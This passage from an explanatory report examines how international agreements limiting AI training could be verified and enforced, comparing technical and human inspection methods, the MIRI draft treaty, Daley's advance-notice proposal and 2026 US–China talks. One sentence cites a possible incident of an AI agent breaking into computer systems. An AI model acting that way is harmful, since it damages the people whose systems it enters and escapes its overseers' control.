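Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six layers, each of which could eventually give evidence of compliance even if the others failed. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps and external sensors. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation, but nobody can schedule an informer's report. The technical layers could run on a schedule, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them without substantial further research. The unsolved problems they list include how to verify from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work, and how to detect data designed to fool a replay.

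The table compares the main methods. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except the one for the taps, which is Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a demonstration device.

| Method | Access needed | When evidence could arrive | What might leak | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code | Code and running systems | During the run | Code, weights and methods | Little or none |
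| Transcripts and partial replay | Sampled chips and a trusted cluster | Usually after the run | Training data and weights, if security fails | 1–5 years |
| Network taps | Cables, a guarded building and a sealed replay room | Within days, with daily audits | Methods and customers' data | A few months for a small team |
| Bandwidth limits | Cabling and cameras | Tampering may show the same day | Very little | Under 1 year |
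| Memory wipes | Each rack's memory | They give no evidence of past work | Very little | No estimate; early tests only |
| Secure processors beside chips | New enclosures for existing chips | Almost at once | Whatever a flaw exposes | 2–5 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes of the records | Minutes or more for each proof | Possibly the model's general structure | No estimate |

A demonstration tap would need much more development before it could work against a hostile government. By April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their design in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers had built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed, but nobody had yet tested the whole design in hardware.

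Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits among the most effective options for an agreement that has to start soon and does not let inspectors see the code. An operator could also unplug its chips to prove that they are not training anything. Inspectors could confirm this by checking the power supply, perhaps with thermal images, without learning any secrets, but the unplugged chips could not do permitted work either.

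## What access, deadlines and responses do proposed AI agreements set?

Fast technical checks are of little use unless an agreement lets inspectors carry them out and somebody acts on the results. No government has signed an agreement that limits AI training, so the rules for one exist only as proposals. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out its rules article by article. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *Plan A* would slow AI development under joint American and Chinese supervision. Daley describes a more modest arrangement, in which each country would announce its largest training runs in advance.

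### Inspections under the MIRI draft

Each member would have 120 days to move every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into declared sites and register it with a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors could then stay at the sites permanently, install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Anyone who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the inspectors the code and data, then get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. American and Chinese officials could also interview AI researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

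A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The accuser could then ask the agreement's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council called for one, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. By comparison, chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait five days to enter an undeclared site, and they cannot search people or private cars.

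But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's own council stops it, and the accused has no vote. The draft's consensus rule might work against a third country that both powers suspected, but the United States could not inspect a hidden Chinese site unless China agreed. The rule would apparently also let either power block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

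Even if the Council cooperates, a fast run could finish before inspectors arrive. Suppose a hidden site starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of the complaint. If the accuser waits five days for an explanation and the Council then decides at once, inspectors enter on day six. About 4,800 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed could finish the run by then. If the accuser goes straight to the Council, inspectors could enter after one day, and the site would need about 29,000 H100s to finish before they did. Inspectors would have much longer if someone noticed the site before the run began, because an undeclared group of 17 H100s would already be a violation.

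The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. If intelligence agencies suspected 100 buildings in one country and had no way to rank them, inspectors would have a one in five chance of entering the right one that year. The Council could raise the limit, but again only by consensus.

### From a finding to the use of force

If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend *protective actions*. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could also take protective actions without the Council's approval if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. The Council would review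 the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force. But in a dispute between the United States and China, there may never be a ruling. The accuser would then have to choose between unilateral sanctions and an attack on a nuclear power, based on evidence the accused had never accepted. A government that thought the accusation was false would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

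The draft tries to make an open breakout harder by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the departing state would have to send its chip clusters abroad or destroy them under supervision. The requirement would help with a state that left for other reasons, but one that left to train a forbidden model would have no reason to give up its chips, and a large data centre could finish the training run within hours.

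Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting states keep their chips shortens the breakout window. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues let states keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models, and they are optimistic that strong monitoring and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. They also mention "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left these out of the draft.

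### Announcing large runs in advance

Daley imagines a less restrictive agreement. Either country could train a model of any size, but would have to declare in advance any run above an agreed amount of computing and let the other country monitor it. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Daley offers this as a test case for thinking about verification, and stresses that a real agreement would also need other countries that host chips.

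He wants checks during training and a "rapid challenge process", because a run that inspectors discover after the owner has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But he does not say how rapid the process should be or who would rule on a refusal. The two countries would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access.

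| | MIRI draft | Daley's test case | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to explain a suspicion | 5 days | Not set | 10 days |
| Decision on a challenge inspection | The United States and China must both agree | Not set | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members stop it within 12 hours |
| Time to enter an undeclared site | 24 hours after the Council's call | Not set | Up to 5 days after notice |
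| Deadline for ruling on a violation | None | None | None |
| Possible responses | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | Extra inspections, loss of market access | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions, referral to the UN |

An agreement of this kind has the advantage that the injured country does not have to stop the violator's run in time, because it can respond with a run of its own. If it discovers an undeclared 29-day run on day 20 and has equally good chips and methods, it can start at once and finish 20 days behind. Detecting the run ten days earlier would halve the gap. Whether a 20-day gap is tolerable depends on how much a country could do with a better model in that time.

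### What *Plan A* would open up

According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), technology that would let the United States and China audit each other's data centres without mutual trust would take one to two years to develop. Until then, the two governments would presumably need cruder methods, such as letting inspectors read the code.

*Plan A* relies less on quick action against small hidden sites. It predicts that a hidden project would need more than a decade to overpower its rivals, so governments could spend months investigating one. They would have far less time if a country seized its own declared data centres and restarted training there.

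*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and describes the group's plan as a verified deal to slow down and be "radically transparent". Readers who responded to the group's announcement disagreed about how transparent AI research should be. One wanted to restrict the publication of research ideas, because somebody might find a way to train a dangerous model on modest hardware. He also wanted to station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. A defender of the plan thought keeping research secret would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

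Another reader pointed out that if each government had people in the other's laboratories, both would learn of any very efficient training method, and either could then use it in secret. This problem is unusual in arms control. Watching inspectors count fuel rods could not have helped Iraq build a bomb faster, but an AI inspector who learns a better training method can help his own government cheat with fewer chips. Access then brings evidence sooner but also shortens the breakout window.

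### Does fear of spying feed on itself?

Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections can reveal too much for a state to accept them. Daley thinks this problem could get worse as negotiations continue. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. Domestic opponents can add to the pressure by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

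Daley says better analysis may not help, because an AI system that can find a forbidden run in a data centre's records might also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. Future systems could extract still more from stored records, so the inspected state has to consider what a rival might learn from today's data in ten years.

The process does not always end in failure. Suppose a state withholds one unit of access, the rival asks for g units more for each unit withheld, and the state withholds h units more for each unit asked. The total withheld is then

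1 + gh + (gh)² + … = 1 / (1 − gh), if gh is less than 1.

With g at 0.8 and h at 0.5, the total settles at about 1.7 units, and a deal may still be possible. If gh is 1 or more, the demands and refusals never settle. Daley does not estimate how strongly governments would react. The historical record is mixed. The INF negotiators accepted limited inspections and some remaining doubt, while the test-ban negotiators of 1963 left underground tests out of their treaty.

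Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. Designers should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but warns that this does not show a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

How much inspectors must reveal depends on what the agreement forbids. Under a complete ban on large runs, they could report each day that a data centre had complied, and a spy would learn almost nothing else from an unbroken series of such reports. Daley's test case requires more openness because each country has to announce its largest runs, so its rival learns when they will happen. If a data centre also reported its daily chip use on a ten-point scale, the reports would contain at most about 1,200 bits a year.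 That is far too little to copy a model, but it could show when a laboratory is training one.

Very limited reports could be enough under the MIRI draft, because it bans the largest training runs. The draft requires challenge inspectors to pass on only relevant information and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But the Coalition Technical Body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or produced, including inspection results. Scher and colleagues think both governments will insist on doing their own analysis. That would reduce doubt about the inspectors' conclusions, but it would also give each government more of the other's data to search for secrets.

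Filtering is least useful at an undeclared building, because a proof about declared chips cannot show whether other chips exist elsewhere. Inspectors still have to go in and look, so the feedback that Daley describes is likely to be strongest at secret military sites, where a state would be most reluctant to admit inspectors.

### Can nuclear experience help?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker considers treaties that regulate AI development requiring very large amounts of computing, with inspectors checking compliance through the hardware. He calls his conclusion "qualified optimism". With some preparation, he argues, the foreseeable difficulties would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. He adds that chip-based methods cannot address every important risk from AI.

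He recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can easily improve. The history of nuclear safeguards supports this, but also shows how slow improvement can be. The additional protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The MIRI draft would allow some changes much sooner. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could lower the computing limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

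Daley sees a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Some Cold War agreements worked because both sides accepted rough parity and knew that neither could escape retaliation. The United States and China have not accepted parity in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If a lead might become permanent, the leader has little reason to warn its rival. A 20-day delay in detection could then be decisive, although it would hardly matter between two countries that each have thousands of warheads.

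Scher and colleagues reject the assumption that anyone could win such a race, because they think superintelligence would probably kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if it were ahead. But they concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Officials may also explain evidence away. A government that was secretly training a model could claim that its chips were forecasting the weather, much as the Soviet Union claimed an innocent purpose for the Krasnoyarsk radar. Officials in the accusing country might accept a weak explanation to save the agreement, or because they feared what they would have to do next. They would probably find it easier to act on doubtful evidence if the first response were an extra inspection. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a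 breach and what the consequences are, as Daley proposes, would also make evidence harder for them to ignore.

The proposals also face domestic obstacles. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that an American president could not simply impose *Plan A*, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts rule on property rights. The same objection applies to the MIRI draft, which suggests that the US government could take control of chips if it compensated their owners. Owners could challenge this in court, and 120 days is a short time to settle such cases. The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, the year after the treaty took effect.

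### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but the agreements they have announced so far do not limit training or provide for inspections. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next talks were due by November.

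The White House announcement did not explain which incidents would require a warning, what each side would have to disclose or when the channel would open, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

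The channel could shorten the delay after an accident, when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding. It would be much less useful for detecting a secret training run, because a cheating government would have to report itself.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This could be a modest start on the joint testing that Daley recommends. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban before governments adopted them, and argues that work on AI would have to move much faster.

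Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic AI safety rules, but it is a weak source for such an important claim. The next day, Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that details of the incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met.

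Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the measures governments could adopt immediately. They suggest that the two countries later notify each other before major training runs, much as in Daley's test case, and only then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the current relationship can support. China wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Trump, however, told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).
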